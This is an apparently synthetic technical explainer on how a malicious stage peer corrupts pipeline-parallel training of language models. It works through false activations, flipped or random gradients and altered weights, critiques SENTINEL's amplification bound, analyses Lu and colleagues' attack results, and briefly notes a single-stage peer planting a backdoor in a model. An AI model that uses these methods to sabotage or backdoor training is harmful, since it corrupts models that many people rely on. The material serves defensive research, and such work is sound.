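# What a malicious stage peer can do in pipeline-parallel training

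## How pipeline-parallel training works and what a stage peer controls

Pipeline-parallel training splits a neural network that is too large for one machine across several. The network is a chain of layers, each of which turns a list of numbers into another list and passes it on. An engineer cuts the chain into consecutive groups of layers, called stages, and puts each stage on its own machine. Companies routinely do this inside datacentres, where one owner controls all the hardware. In the 2020s researchers also began doing it over the internet, on machines that belong to strangers. Such a machine, called a stage peer, can send its neighbours numbers that it never properly computed, or alter the layers it stores, and the rest of the pipeline will go on training with the result.

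Models are split because training them can take more memory than one graphics card has. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does, but it also has to store other data. Adam, a very widely used optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights), stores two extra numbers for every weight. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a language model with 8.6 billion weights. At four bytes per number, the weights take up about 34 GB and Adam's numbers another 69 GB, not counting gradients or intermediate results. An RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, has 24 GB.

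In data parallelism, the other common way to share the work, every machine holds a full copy of the model, works on different text, and averages its weight gradients with the others. Adding machines makes training faster, but each one still has to fit the whole model. Covenant-72B, a data-parallel run with outside participants, had about 20 peers with eight B200 GPUs each, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026). Cruz's *Orion-100B* puts the rent for such a peer at roughly $50 an hour. Cruz's own run trained a 100-billion-parameter model by pipeline parallelism, and a peer there needed a single A100 GPU, at $1.25 an hour. This low price is the method's attraction, but it also lets hostile participants join cheaply.

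### One micro-batch, forward and back

Training text enters the pipeline in micro-batches, small portions that each pass through all the stages as a unit. Number the stages from 1 to $p$. Stage $s$ holds weights $\theta_s$ and computes

$$h_s = f_s(h_{s-1}; \theta_s)$$

where $f_s$ stands for the whole group of layers, $h_{s-1}$ is the activation that arrives from the previous stage, and $h_s$ is the activation that goes to the next. The first stage starts from $h_0$, the text itself, in the form of tokens (words or pieces of words). The last stage produces a probability for every possible next token and compares these with the token that really came next. The outcome is the loss $\mathcal{L}$, a single number that is high when the model gave the right token a low probability.

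Activations are big. In Pluralis-8B a text had 4,096 tokens and each token a vector of 5,120 numbers, so about 21 million numbers would have had to cross every stage boundary. Avraham and colleagues cut this roughly a hundredfold by building the model so that the part of each vector which changes always lies in a small shared subspace, and sending only the coordinates. (A false message then decodes into that subspace as well. This narrows what a peer can send, but about 51 free numbers per token leave plenty of room for wrong ones.)

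The loss tells the operator how badly the model did, but not which weights to change. The backward pass works that out, starting at the last stage. Write $g_s$ for the activation gradient $\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial h_s$, which gives, for every number in $h_s$, how much the loss would move if that number moved a little. Stage $s$ receives $g_s$ from downstream and uses the chain rule of calculus to compute two different gradients from it:

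$$g_{s-1} = \left(\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial h_{s-1}}\right)^{\top} g_s, \qquad G_s = \left(\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial \theta_s}\right)^{\top} g_s.$$

The activation gradient $g_{s-1}$ goes upstream to the peer that supplied $h_{s-1}$, which repeats the procedure for its own layers. The weight gradient $G_s$ belongs to stage $s$ and never goes to another stage. People often call both "the gradient", which causes confusion. They differ in size because $g_{s-1}$ has one entry for each number in the stage's input, while $G_s$ has one for each of the stage's weights.

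Both formulas need derivatives of $f_s$ at the input the peer received earlier. Storing every intermediate result until the backward pass arrives would take too much memory, so peers in Agora (the system that trained Pluralis-8B) run the forward pass again from a saved copy of $h_{s-1}$.

Once enough micro-batches have gone through, the peer averages its weight gradients and gives the average to the optimizer. The simplest optimizer subtracts a small multiple of it, $\theta_s \leftarrow \theta_s - \eta G_s$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight and uses those:

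$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)G_s, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)G_s^2, \qquad \theta_s \leftarrow \theta_s - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $m$ is an average of the recent gradients and $v$ is an average of their squares. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much of the old average is kept at each step, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The full rule also corrects for both averages starting at zero, and AdamW, the variant used in Pluralis-8B, shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Together $m$ and $v$ make up the optimizer state. Two peers with identical weights and gradients will take different steps if their optimizer states differ, so anyone who can edit $m$ and $v$ can influence later weight updates without editing the weights directly.

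### Stages, replicas and routing

If each stage ran on only one machine, training would halt whenever a machine left. Systems that train over the internet therefore keep several replicas of each stage, forming a grid of stages and replicas. Cruz's run had 16 stages with 3 replicas each, using 48 GPUs. Peers in adjacent stages exchange activations and activation gradients. Data parallelism occurs only within a stage, where replicas hold the same layers, process different micro-batches, and every so often combine their gradients or weights in an all-reduce, which leaves them all with the same average.

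Agora and IOTA (the system behind Cruz's run) both build on SWARM, which Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues introduced in *SWARM Parallelism* (2023). In SWARM, small routing programs pick a peer for each micro-batch at each stage, so there are no fixed rows. The designers call these programs trainers, although they hold no weights and need no GPU. A trainer picks the peer with the least total processing time so far, so a peer that works twice as fast gets twice as many micro-batches. If the chosen peer fails to answer, the trainer bans it for a few minutes and tries another peer in the same stage. When a stage has accumulated enough weight gradients, its peers average them and update their weights. A new peer downloads the current weights and optimizer state from peers already in the stage. Ryabinin and colleagues trained a model of about a billion parameters this way for about four weeks,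 on 400 cloud GPUs that the provider could withdraw at any moment. The model's learning curve looked much like that of ordinary data-parallel training.

These mechanisms are designed to handle machines that crash or stall. The system bans a peer that stops responding, but not one that returns a wrong answer on time. Because the wiring is random, a bad peer's output also reaches many different neighbours over the course of a run, whereas in a fixed grid it would stay in one row until the next all-reduce. Load balancing would also send more work to a peer that skips its calculations, because that peer replies quickly.

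### What a stage peer can corrupt

A stage peer receives $h_{s-1}$ and $g_s$ and computes $h_s$, $g_{s-1}$ and $G_s$. It sends $h_s$ downstream and $g_{s-1}$ upstream, and it stores $\theta_s$ and the optimizer state. A malicious peer can corrupt any of the three values it computes.

| Point of corruption | Who could observe it | What that observer lacks for a check |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing activation $h_s$ | The next peer downstream | The input $h_{s-1}$ and the weights $\theta_s$ |
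| Outgoing activation gradient $g_{s-1}$ | The peer upstream that supplied $h_{s-1}$ | The weights $\theta_s$ and the incoming gradient $g_s$ |
| Stored weights and optimizer state | Replicas of the same stage, when they average or copy state | The micro-batches from which the peer learned |

A replica of the same stage has the right weights to check an activation, but it was processing a different micro-batch. To verify $h_s$ fully, someone would need both the input and the weights, and would have to repeat the stage's entire computation. Even this check would be inexact in Agora, because replicas run their own optimizers and average only 5% of their weights at a time. They drift apart between rounds, so a mismatch does not prove cheating. Avraham and colleagues return each micro-batch's backward pass to the peer that ran its forward pass because another honest replica would compute a somewhat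 different gradient.

Relays that pass data between peers could also observe it. During the Pluralis-8B run, every activation and activation gradient passed through a trainer between peers, so a trainer could in principle have compared the outputs of many replicas. Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, has since removed this step. *Training Architecture*, part of Pluralis' current documentation, describes peers that send activations directly to a peer in the next stage. This shortens the path but removes a natural place to inspect the traffic.

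Corrupted storage differs from a corrupted message because a peer with altered weights can afterwards follow the protocol exactly, sending the activations its layers actually produce. In Agora, a false weight gradient also counts as corrupted storage, since it stays on the peer and acts only through the weights it changes. In SWARM, the replicas average their weight gradients. Researchers invented robust aggregation to deal with false gradients in this kind of averaging, using methods that replace the plain average and limit the influence of outliers.

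### The usual threat model

Most of this discussion rests on the assumptions in *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026). *SENTINEL* assumes that hostile peers sit in one or more middle stages and make up less than half of the replicas in any stage, so a stage with three replicas can have at most one. It treats the first and last stages as honest because they process the data and compute the loss. It also assumes at first that attackers do not cooperate, and relaxes that assumption later.

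Trusting the first and last stages rules out several attacks. A hostile first stage could replace the training text. A hostile last stage could score the model against false labels (in language modelling, the labels are the next tokens) or invent the activation gradient from which every other stage learns. A middle peer normally handles only the vectors it exchanges with its neighbours, not the text or the labels.

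The assumption matches practice in at least one large run, Pluralis-8B, where outside contributors could join only the middle stages and Pluralis ran the first and last itself. Avraham and colleagues cite the need for stable machines and fast connections, not security, but the restriction still kept outside attackers out of those two stages. An admission server also assigned each newcomer a stage, so an attacker could not count on getting a particular one.

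A malicious peer's motive affects which false numbers it sends. A saboteur wants the run to fail or to waste everyone's money, and doesn't mind if the loss visibly jumps. A free-rider wants the reward without the work. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives the example of a peer that returns random gradients because they take less compute than correct ones. IOTA ties participation to a token economy, and Agora gives contributors points for computing. The free-rider doesn't want to harm the model and would be happy for the other replicas to make up for the missing work. Someone who wants targeted manipulation, such as a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger), needs the training to succeed, because nobody will use a ruined model. An operator who watches only the loss curve has a decent chance of noticing sabotage but would probably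 miss a backdoor.

A peer can also leave the training intact and try to reconstruct private text from the activations it receives, as Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025) showed in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*. This is a privacy attack, separate from the corruption of training discussed here.

### Open runs in 2026

Pluralis-8B trained on about 500 billion tokens from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Over those 40 days, 330 contributor nodes took part, and Avraham and colleagues logged 669 joins and 607 departures. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists another run, Pluralis-13B, which trained on 62.4 billion tokens in September 2026 and tested the direct peer-to-peer routing. Snewin counted more than 1,700 consumer GPUs in Node0-7.5B, the predecessor from a year earlier.

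These figures overstate how much of the work the outsiders did at any one time. In a snapshot of Pluralis' public dashboard from early in the 8B run, Pluralis' own machines supplied 92% of the computing power and contributors supplied 8%. Pluralis also trained the first 5,000 steps alone. After that it kept 44 nodes in the run, with 8 in the first stage, 16 in the last and 4 in each of the five between, so every middle stage had some replicas the operator could trust.

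IOTA has operated at a larger scale but with more restricted participation. For the 100-billion-parameter run, Macrocosmos, the company that develops IOTA, used rented GPUs in five datacentres in the United States, trained on 1.1 billion tokens over about two days, and postponed admitting untrusted peers. The public can join a separate, smaller effort called Train at Home, which Macrocosmos' *Subnet 9 IOTA* advertises as open to anyone. When Macrocosmos launched IOTA in June 2025, it had a 15-billion-parameter target model split into five stages and let anyone join. Cruz writes that it "fell over almost immediately" from a mixture of overload and adversarial attacks, but doesn't say what the attackers did or how much they contributed to the collapse.

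Today, such a run relies mostly on the admission check to keep out hostile peers. Agora's server can test whether a new node runs an unmodified copy of the software, and it ties each node to an identity that the operator can ban. Snewin calls the code check in Node0 a weak form of verification. Pluralis also monitors gradient statistics, but each node reports its own, so a dishonest node could report false ones. A defence against peers who pass admission and then try to disrupt training is on the roadmap in Pluralis' *Overview* of Agora, marked "not yet implemented".

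## How one corrupted stage affects the others: a worked example

This example uses a pipeline of three stages with one weight each, which is small enough to work through by hand. Each stage multiplies its input by its weight, so $h_1 = w_1 x$, $h_2 = w_2 h_1$ and the output is $h_3 = w_3 h_2$. The input is $x = 1$, the weights are $(1, 2, 1)$ and the target is 3. The loss is $\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 (h_3 - 3)^2$, and every stage uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1.

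If every peer is honest, the activations are 1, 2 and 2. The output is 1 too low and the loss is 0.5. Stage 3 starts the backward pass with $g_3 = h_3 - 3 = -1$, which is negative because a higher output would lower the loss. It multiplies $g_3$ by its input to get its weight gradient, $G_3 = -1 \times 2 = -2$, and by its weight to get the activation gradient it sends upstream, $g_2 = -1 \times 1 = -1$. Stage 2 does the same and gets $G_2 = -1 \times 1 = -1$ and $g_1 = -1 \times 2 = -2$. Stage 1 gets $G_1 = -2$. Each stage then subtracts a tenth of its weight gradient from its weight. The weights become $(1.2, 2.1, 1.2)$ and the output becomes 3.024, close to the target of 3.

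### Three ways for stage 2 to spoil the step

Suppose stage 2 computes $h_2 = 2$ but sends $-2$, and every other calculation is honest. Stage 3 outputs $-2$, which is 5 below the target, so $g_3 = -5$. Its weight gradient is $-5 \times -2 = 10$, and its weight falls from 1 to 0, which is the right response to a negative input and a positive target. The activation gradients sent upstream are $g_2 = -5$ and $g_1 = -10$, five times their honest values, so stage 2's weight rises to 2.5 and stage 1's to 2. The weights are now $(2, 2.5, 0)$, and stages 1 and 3 have both been damaged even though they followed the rules. An honest forward pass now gives 0, which raises the loss from 0.5 to 4.5.

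The damage gets worse if stage 2 then follows the protocol. With $w_3 = 0$, the gradient $g_2 = g_3 w_3$ is also zero, so the next step leaves the weights of stages 1 and 2 unchanged. Stage 3 makes the whole correction, using an input that has grown to 5, and overshoots. The output becomes 7.5 and the loss about 10.1.

Now suppose stage 2 sends the right activation but flips the sign of the gradient it sends upstream, so that stage 1 receives $+2$ instead of $-2$. Only stage 1 updates its weight in the wrong direction, to 0.8 instead of 1.2. The output is then 2.016, and the loss falls only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.484. An honest second step takes the output to 3.14, so a single false gradient does little harm here. If stage 2 instead flips the sign again on that second step, the output drops to 1.65 and the loss rises to 0.91, even though the weights of stages 2 and 3 have both increased.

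In the last case, stage 2 overwrites its stored weight with $-2$ and then computes everything faithfully. As with the false activation, stage 3 receives $-2$ and reduces its weight to 0. But stage 2 now sends $g_1 = -5 \times -2 = +10$ upstream rather than $-10$, so stage 1's weight falls to 0 instead of rising to 2.

| What stage 2 does | $h_2$ sent | $g_1$ sent | Weights after the step | Next output | Loss |
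|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 2 | −2 | (1.2, 2.1, 1.2) | 3.024 | 0.0003 |
| Sends a false activation | −2 | −10 | (2, 2.5, 0) | 0 | 4.5 |
| Sends a false activation gradient | 2 | 2 | (0.8, 2.1, 1.2) | 2.016 | 0.484 |
| Alters its stored weight | −2 | 10 | (0, −1.5, 0) | 0 | 4.5 |

The two values of $g_1$ differ because stage 2 differentiated a different function in each case. When it sent the false activation of $-2$, it still differentiated as if it had multiplied by $+2$, so its gradient does not match what the pipeline computed. After altering its weight, stage 2 does multiply by $-2$, so $+10$ is the true derivative of the loss for the altered network. Its neighbours therefore adapt to the alteration, and the gradient step reduces the altered network's loss from 12.5 to 4.5.

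(Both outer weights landing on exactly 0 is a quirk of these numbers, and it leaves training stuck, because every gradient is then zero. If the outer weights start slightly unequal and the steps are small, one of them passes through zero and turns negative. Two negative weights multiply to a positive one, and the network reaches 3 with the altered stage still in place.)

Restoring stage 2's weight to 2 would not undo this, because the honest stages now depend on the alteration. With both outer weights at 0, the output would stay at 0. In the version that reaches 3, restoring the sign would turn the output negative. An attacker can also use the same mechanism for subtler purposes. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle* describes how a peer with a single stage put a backdoor into a whole language model.

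### How far each kind of corruption spreads

The chain rule gives the same pattern for any number of stages. Write $J_j = \partial h_j / \partial h_{j-1}$ for the Jacobian of stage $j$, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. If stage $s$ sends $h_s + \delta$ instead of $h_s$, the final output changes by approximately

$$\Delta h_p \approx J_p J_{p-1} \cdots J_{s+1}\,\delta.$$

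Every activation after stage $s$ is therefore wrong, even though honest peers compute it, because their inputs are corrupted. This makes the loss wrong, along with every activation gradient $g_j$ that the backward pass derives from it. A stage's weight gradient $G_j$ combines $g_j$ with the derivative $\partial h_j / \partial \theta_j$. Downstream of the attacker, both are wrong, because the derivative depends on the corrupted input. At the attacker's stage and upstream of it, only $g_j$ is wrong. A single false activation therefore changes the weight gradients of all the stages.

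A false activation gradient has a narrower reach. If stage $s$ adds an error $\Delta$ to $g_{s-1}$, the weight gradient of an upstream stage $i$ changes by

$$\Delta G_i = \left(\frac{\partial h_{s-1}}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{\top} \Delta ,$$

and the later stages update correctly, since their activations and gradients were right. Dolatabadi and colleagues state the same rule, and it holds for one step. At the next step the upstream stages have different weights and send different activations, so the error reaches everyone. In the example, stage 1 then sends 0.8 where it would have sent 1.2, and stage 3 receives 1.68 instead of 2.52. Stage 3's weight gradient is $-1.65$; in the honest run it would have been $+0.06$. (An optimizer that keeps running averages also carries the error into later steps.)

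Like a false activation, an altered weight changes the activations sent forward and the gradients sent back. It does so on every micro-batch until training or a fresh copy of the weights overwrites the altered value.

When a stage has several replicas, the error can also spread between them. The stage averages its replicas' weight gradients, so a corrupted gradient from one replica also affects the weight updates of replicas that never handled the bad micro-batch. With $d$ replicas, each update includes the corrupted contribution divided by $d$.

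This makes it hard to tell which peer is at fault. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that an honest stage that receives a vector of zeros can only process it and pass on the result. Dolatabadi and colleagues add that a disturbance can grow as it moves downstream and cross a detector's threshold only several stages later, so the detector flags an honest peer. They therefore check the stages in order. Once a check between two stages flags a peer, later checks mark that micro-batch as tainted and stop counting its anomalies against the peers that handle it. In the backward pass, the affected peers receive a running average of past gradients in place of the tainted ones.

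### Residual connections and normalisation

Two features of a language model's layers affect how a disturbance travels. The first is the residual connection, which adds a layer's result to its input in a transformer, the standard design for language models. The input $h$ becomes $h + F(h)$, and a disturbance $\delta$ becomes roughly $\delta + J_F\,\delta$. If $F$ multiplies its input by 0.1, ten layers with residual connections increase a disturbance to about 2.6 times its original size, while ten layers without them would shrink it to a ten-billionth.

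In *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, Emadi (2026) writes the combined Jacobian of such layers as the identity matrix plus other terms. The identity term passes a signal through unchanged, but Emadi warns that the other terms can partly cancel it, so it doesn't guarantee that any minimum amount gets through. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) found that the deeper layers of one common design have Jacobians close to the identity, so a false message that enters there would pass through nearly unchanged.

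The other feature is normalisation. LayerNorm, a common form, subtracts the mean from a token's vector, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned gain and offset. Emadi proves that the size of the result has a limit that depends only on the gain and offset. This protects against false messages that are merely too big. LayerNorm almost exactly undoes the change if an attacker multiplies a vector by 100, but if the attacker multiplies it by $-1$, as in the example, the normalised vector comes out reversed and no smaller.

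The effect also depends on where the normalisation sits. Pre-norm transformers normalise only the input to $F$, so an oversized message remains in the main stream, and the ordinary-sized contributions of later layers are small beside it. Post-norm transformers normalise the sum $h + F(h)$, which resets the size immediately, but the oversized message can still affect the backward pass. According to *KiteNorm* (2026), the Jacobian of LayerNorm has a norm of at most the gain divided by $\sigma$, and in a post-norm network it multiplies both the residual path and the path through $F$. An inflated activation with a large $\sigma$ can therefore shrink the gradient passed upstream, and the honest stages there would learn little from that micro-batch.

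Research on faulty hardware gives some idea of how a corrupted stage affects training. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in two small pre-norm language models, corrupting 100,000 numbers at 1% of steps. Their results show that the size of a jump in the loss is a poor guide to lasting harm. Faults in the outputs of whole transformer blocks, the closest match to a false message between stages, made the loss jump, but normalisation and later clean updates gradually reduced the damage. Faults in the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to decide which tokens matter to each other, barely changed the loss at the time but left the largest error at the end of training.

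In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that faults in the forward pass had little effect, while some in the backward pass raised the gradient norm from about 2 to as much as $10^{19}$. In the three-stage example, the false activation instead did more harm than the false gradient. But the faults in the study struck one small part of a GPU in about one step in ten, whereas a malicious peer can replace an entire message every time. When Dolatabadi and colleagues measured deliberate tampering, they found that false activations were as much of a threat as false gradients.

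Gradient clipping, which scales the whole gradient down when its norm exceeds a limit, contained most of the spikes that Altenbernd and colleagues saw. In the three-stage network, the honest gradient $(-2, -1, -2)$ has norm 3, and the false activation produces $(-10, -5, 10)$, with norm 15. Clipping this to norm 3 limits how far it can move the weights but keeps its direction, giving $(-2, -1, 2)$. The weights become $(1.2, 2.1, 0.8)$ and the output 2.016. This is far better than the output of 0 without clipping, but the step is still wasted because stage 3 has moved the wrong way.

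### The amplification factor in SENTINEL

Dolatabadi and colleagues try to put a ceiling on the damage from a false activation. Lemma E.4 of *SENTINEL* concerns a stage with $d$ replicas, one of which sends an activation that is off by $\delta$. According to the lemma, the stage's averaged weight gradient changes by at most

$$\|\Delta G_s\| \le \frac{A_s}{d}\,\|\delta\|, \qquad A_s = L_\theta^{(s)} \prod_{j>s} L_f^{(j)} .$$

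Here $L_\theta^{(s)}$ is the maximum sensitivity of stage $s$'s output to a small change in its weights, and $L_f^{(j)}$ is the maximum sensitivity of stage $j$'s output to a change in its input. $A_s$ is the amplification factor, which the lemma calls $G_s$ but is renamed here to avoid a clash with the weight gradient. The paper uses $A_s$ to bound the gradient error caused by the largest disturbance that escapes detection, then uses that bound to guarantee that training ends up near a point where the gradient is zero.

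The lemma holds in a first check on the three-stage network with one replica. There, $A_2 = |h_1| \times |w_3| = 1$ and the false activation is off by 4, so $G_2$ should change by at most 4. It goes from $-1$ to $-5$, a change of exactly 4.

This works only because $w_3$ is 1. If the weights are $(1, 1, 2)$, which also give an output of 2, and stage 2 sends 1.1 instead of 1, the output becomes 2.2, $g_3$ goes from $-1$ to $-0.8$, and $G_2 = g_3 w_3 h_1$ goes from $-2$ to $-1.6$. This change of 0.4 exceeds the lemma's bound of $1 \times 2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$, even though the disturbance is small and every stage is linear.

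The problem also appears if we multiply the loss by ten. Every gradient and every change in a gradient becomes ten times as large, but the supposed limit stays the same because $A_s$ does not depend on the loss.

The lemma's proof mistakenly sets the change in the activation gradient equal to the later Jacobians times $\delta$, which is the change in the network's *output*. It omits two steps needed to get the change in the gradient: using the second derivative of the loss to find how the new output changes the loss's derivative, and carrying that change back through the same stages.

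Dangel, Harmeling and Hennig (2019), in *Modular Block-diagonal Curvature Approximations for Feedforward Architectures*, give the exact rule for passing second derivatives back through one module of a network, and *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) derives a special case of it. Applied stage by stage, the rule gives, for small $\delta$,

$$\Delta g_s \approx \Big( J^{\top} H_{\mathcal{L}}\, J \;+\; \sum_{j>s} P_j^{\top} C_j P_j \Big)\,\delta .$$

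Here $J = J_p \cdots J_{s+1}$ is the product of the later stages' Jacobians, and $H_{\mathcal{L}}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. The sum arises because the later stages are nonlinear, so their Jacobians change with their inputs. In each term, $P_j$ is the product of the Jacobians between stage $s$ and the input of stage $j$, and $C_j$ is the curvature of stage $j$, weighted by the gradient that reaches it. In the counterexample the stages are linear, so the sum is zero and $J^{\top} H_{\mathcal{L}} J = 2 \times 1 \times 2 = 4$. Multiplying by 0.1 gives the observed 0.4.

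The lemma assumes that the disturbance acts "through the local Jacobian only". At best, this justifies leaving out the curvature terms, but not $H_{\mathcal{L}}$ or the second $J$.

The derivation can be repaired, at a price. If $\Lambda$ is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss and $M_j$ a limit on the curvature of stage $j$, then for small disturbances

$$\|\Delta G_s\| \lesssim \frac{L_\theta^{(s)}}{d} \Big( \Lambda \prod_{j>s} \big(L_f^{(j)}\big)^2 + \sum_{j>s} M_j \|g_j\| \prod_{s<i<j} \big(L_f^{(i)}\big)^2 \Big)\, \|\delta\| .$$

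For the usual language-modelling loss, $\Lambda$ is at most ½ when measured at the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. The limits $M_j$, however, are extra assumptions, and *SENTINEL* gives no values for them. With ten later stages that each amplify by 1.5, squaring raises the lemma's product from about 58 to about 3,300.

The argument from the lemma to the guarantee has two further gaps. First, the lemma covers only the weights of the attacker's own stage, but a false activation disturbs every stage. In the original example, the three weight gradients changed by $-8$, $-4$ and $+12$, and the lemma deals only with the $-4$. (The disturbance was also too large for small-disturbance formulas, which would have predicted $-4$ for stage 3 instead of $+12$.) Second, the proof shows that a small enough disturbance escapes the detector, then assumes that every disturbance that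 escapes is small. That does not follow, because a large disturbance may barely move the statistics that the detector measures.

The amplification factor is therefore best read qualitatively. A disturbance can grow or shrink by a multiple at each later stage, and averaging over more replicas dilutes it. Dolatabadi and colleagues also infer that attacks on early stages are typically amplified more because more stages follow, but this holds only if those stages amplify on the whole. Even then, the product of the stages' separate maxima is only an upper bound. The actual amplification may be far lower, because the direction one stage stretches most may not be the direction the next stage stretches most. *Spike No More* (2023) bounds the ordinary gradient of a transformer with the same kind of product. A single product is correct there because the gradient travels only backward. The error from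 a false activation gradient also travels upstream once, starting at the attacker's stage, so a formula with a single product of Jacobians over the stages it crosses does bound the damage in that step.

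## Flipped activations and random gradients in a single pipeline

The first published attack on pipeline-parallel training used false messages much like those in the worked example. In *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, Lu, Dai and colleagues split language models across six machines and had a middle stage send negated activations downstream or random numbers upstream. They released a preprint in December 2023 and presented a revised version as a position paper at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in July 2024. Earlier research on keeping such pipelines running had dealt with machines that crash or disappear but had not considered sabotage by their owners.

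### The experiment

All the runs were fine-tuning: they started from a finished public model and trained it further on new text. The main results cover two models, OPT-350M and GPT2-1.5B, with 350 million and 1.5 billion weights. The text came from Wikipedia articles (WikiText), abstracts of scientific papers on arXiv, and web pages (OpenWebText). Lu and colleagues used GPipe, a Google library for pipeline-parallel training. Each stage ran on one machine and had no replicas, so no honest copy of a stage could dilute a bad gradient.

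The first and last stages were always honest. In a fixed share of iterations, called the attack rate, one middle stage was malicious, not necessarily the same one each time. The main experiment used attack rates of 0.3 and 0.7.

In the forward attack, the hostile stage computes $h_s$ correctly but sends $-h_s$, which flips the sign of every number without changing its size. In the backward attack, the stage replaces the activation gradient it should send upstream with a vector of the same shape, made of random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This noise is probably also far too large. Dolatabadi and colleagues note that activation gradients are orders of magnitude smaller than activations, so a correct gradient would rarely contain numbers near 1.

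Lu and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\Big).$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/30 would have a perplexity of 30, and guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens that both models choose from would give a perplexity of about 50,000. Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, it makes differences look larger. A rise in perplexity from 29.77 to 2,128.31 is a factor of 71, but the loss only rises from 3.39 to 7.66.

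| Model and text | Clean | Forward, 0.3 | Forward, 0.5 | Forward, 0.7 | Backward, 0.3 | Backward, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, WikiText | 29.77 | 24.82 | – | 52.37 | 27.73 | 2,128.31 |
| OPT-350M, arXiv | 22.61 | 20.90 | 601.92 | 1,383.81 | 56.14 | 1,384.22 |
| OPT-350M, OpenWebText | 41.38 | 38.30 | 3,563.56 | 3,578.41 | 355.31 | 3,584.42 |
| GPT2-1.5B, WikiText | 40.05 | 56.43 | – | 2,503.65 | 25.45 | 788.4 |
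| GPT2-1.5B, arXiv | 35.34 | 28.89 | 185.11 | 843.38 | 23.42 | 275.4 |
| GPT2-1.5B, OpenWebText | 53.41 | 988.80 | 2,435.17 | 3,226.01 | 104.87 | 2,064.69 |

(The column for rate 0.5 comes from a separate test of the defence, in which Lu and colleagues ran only the forward attack and left out WikiText.)

At the higher rate, all twelve attacked models perform worse than the clean ones. The forward attack on OPT-350M with WikiText has the smallest effect, raising perplexity by a factor of 1.8. In the other eleven cases, perplexity rises by a factor of 8 to 87. In the ICML version, Lu and colleagues write that the increase exceeds 200 times at this rate, but their own table contradicts this. In the preprint, they describe the backward attack as raising perplexity at least sevenfold and often by several tens of times, which does fit the numbers.

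Some of the ruined OPT models have almost the same perplexity. On arXiv abstracts the two attacks end at 1,383.81 and 1,384.22, and on OpenWebText three different runs end within 21 points of each other, near 3,575. Lu and colleagues do not comment on this. These models may all have fallen back on predicting tokens by how common they are. The last stage is honest and receives the true labels, so it can still learn rough token frequencies even if nothing useful reaches it from upstream. Such a model would do much better than random guessing and would score about the same whichever attack had ruined the rest of it. GPT2-1.5B shows no such match, so this explanation is at best partial.

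### Why some attacked models beat the clean ones

At an attack rate of 0.3, seven of the twelve attacked models have a lower perplexity than the clean model, which, taken at face value, would mean that the attacks improve training. For example, GPT2-1.5B's perplexity on WikiText falls from 40.05 to 25.45 when a stage sends random gradients in three iterations out of ten.

Lu and colleagues offer two reasons. First, honest iterations outnumber hostile ones at this rate, so the model can still converge. Second, the clean model may have overfitted, learning its training text so closely that it got worse at predicting other text. The runs were long, and Lu and colleagues had switched off dropout, a common safeguard against overfitting that sets random activations to zero during training. Their defence compares the outputs of two copies of the same layers, and dropout would have made those outputs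 differ by chance.

An outside measurement supports the overfitting explanation. *GPTQ* (2022), a paper on compressing language models, gives the perplexity of OPT-350M on WikiText without any fine-tuning as 22.00. The clean fine-tuned model scored 29.77, so further training on Wikipedia text seems to have made the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. (The comparison is rough. A model predicts better when it sees more of the preceding text, and the two papers may have cut the text into pieces of different lengths.)

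The defence results point the same way. Lu and colleagues tested their defence on four models and two text datasets, with half of all iterations attacked, and the defended model beat the clean one in all eight cases. For Bloom-560M on arXiv abstracts, perplexity was 22.54 with both attack and defence, and 67.15 with neither. The defence skips suspect stages, which Lu and colleagues compare to stochastic depth, where random layers are dropped during training to reduce overfitting. The comparison is reasonable, but a threefold improvement over an undisturbed run mainly suggests that the undisturbed run was poor.

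A clean run stopped at its best point would have settled the matter. The published curves show only the training loss, which keeps falling while a model overfits. Each setting also has just one number, so it is unclear how much the results would vary across repeated runs.

The weak baseline makes the results at rate 0.3 hard to interpret, whether perplexity fell or rose. One attacked model has a perplexity of 24.82, compared with 29.77 for an overfitted baseline, but a well-tuned clean model could easily have a lower perplexity than either, so the seven improvements do not show that the attack was harmless. Two of the five increases in perplexity are large enough to take seriously without repeated runs. The forward attack on GPT2-1.5B with OpenWebText raised it from 53.41 to 988.80, and the backward attack on OPT-350M with the same text raised it from 41.38 to 355.31. In the other three cases,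 perplexity rose by factors of 1.4 to 2.5.

At rate 0.7, the backward attack took OPT-350M's perplexity on WikiText from around 22 at the start of the run to 2,128 at the end. The run therefore destroyed abilities that the model already had, and no plausible correction to the clean baseline changes that conclusion. For the forward attack, the damage also grows with the attack rate in all four cases with results at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

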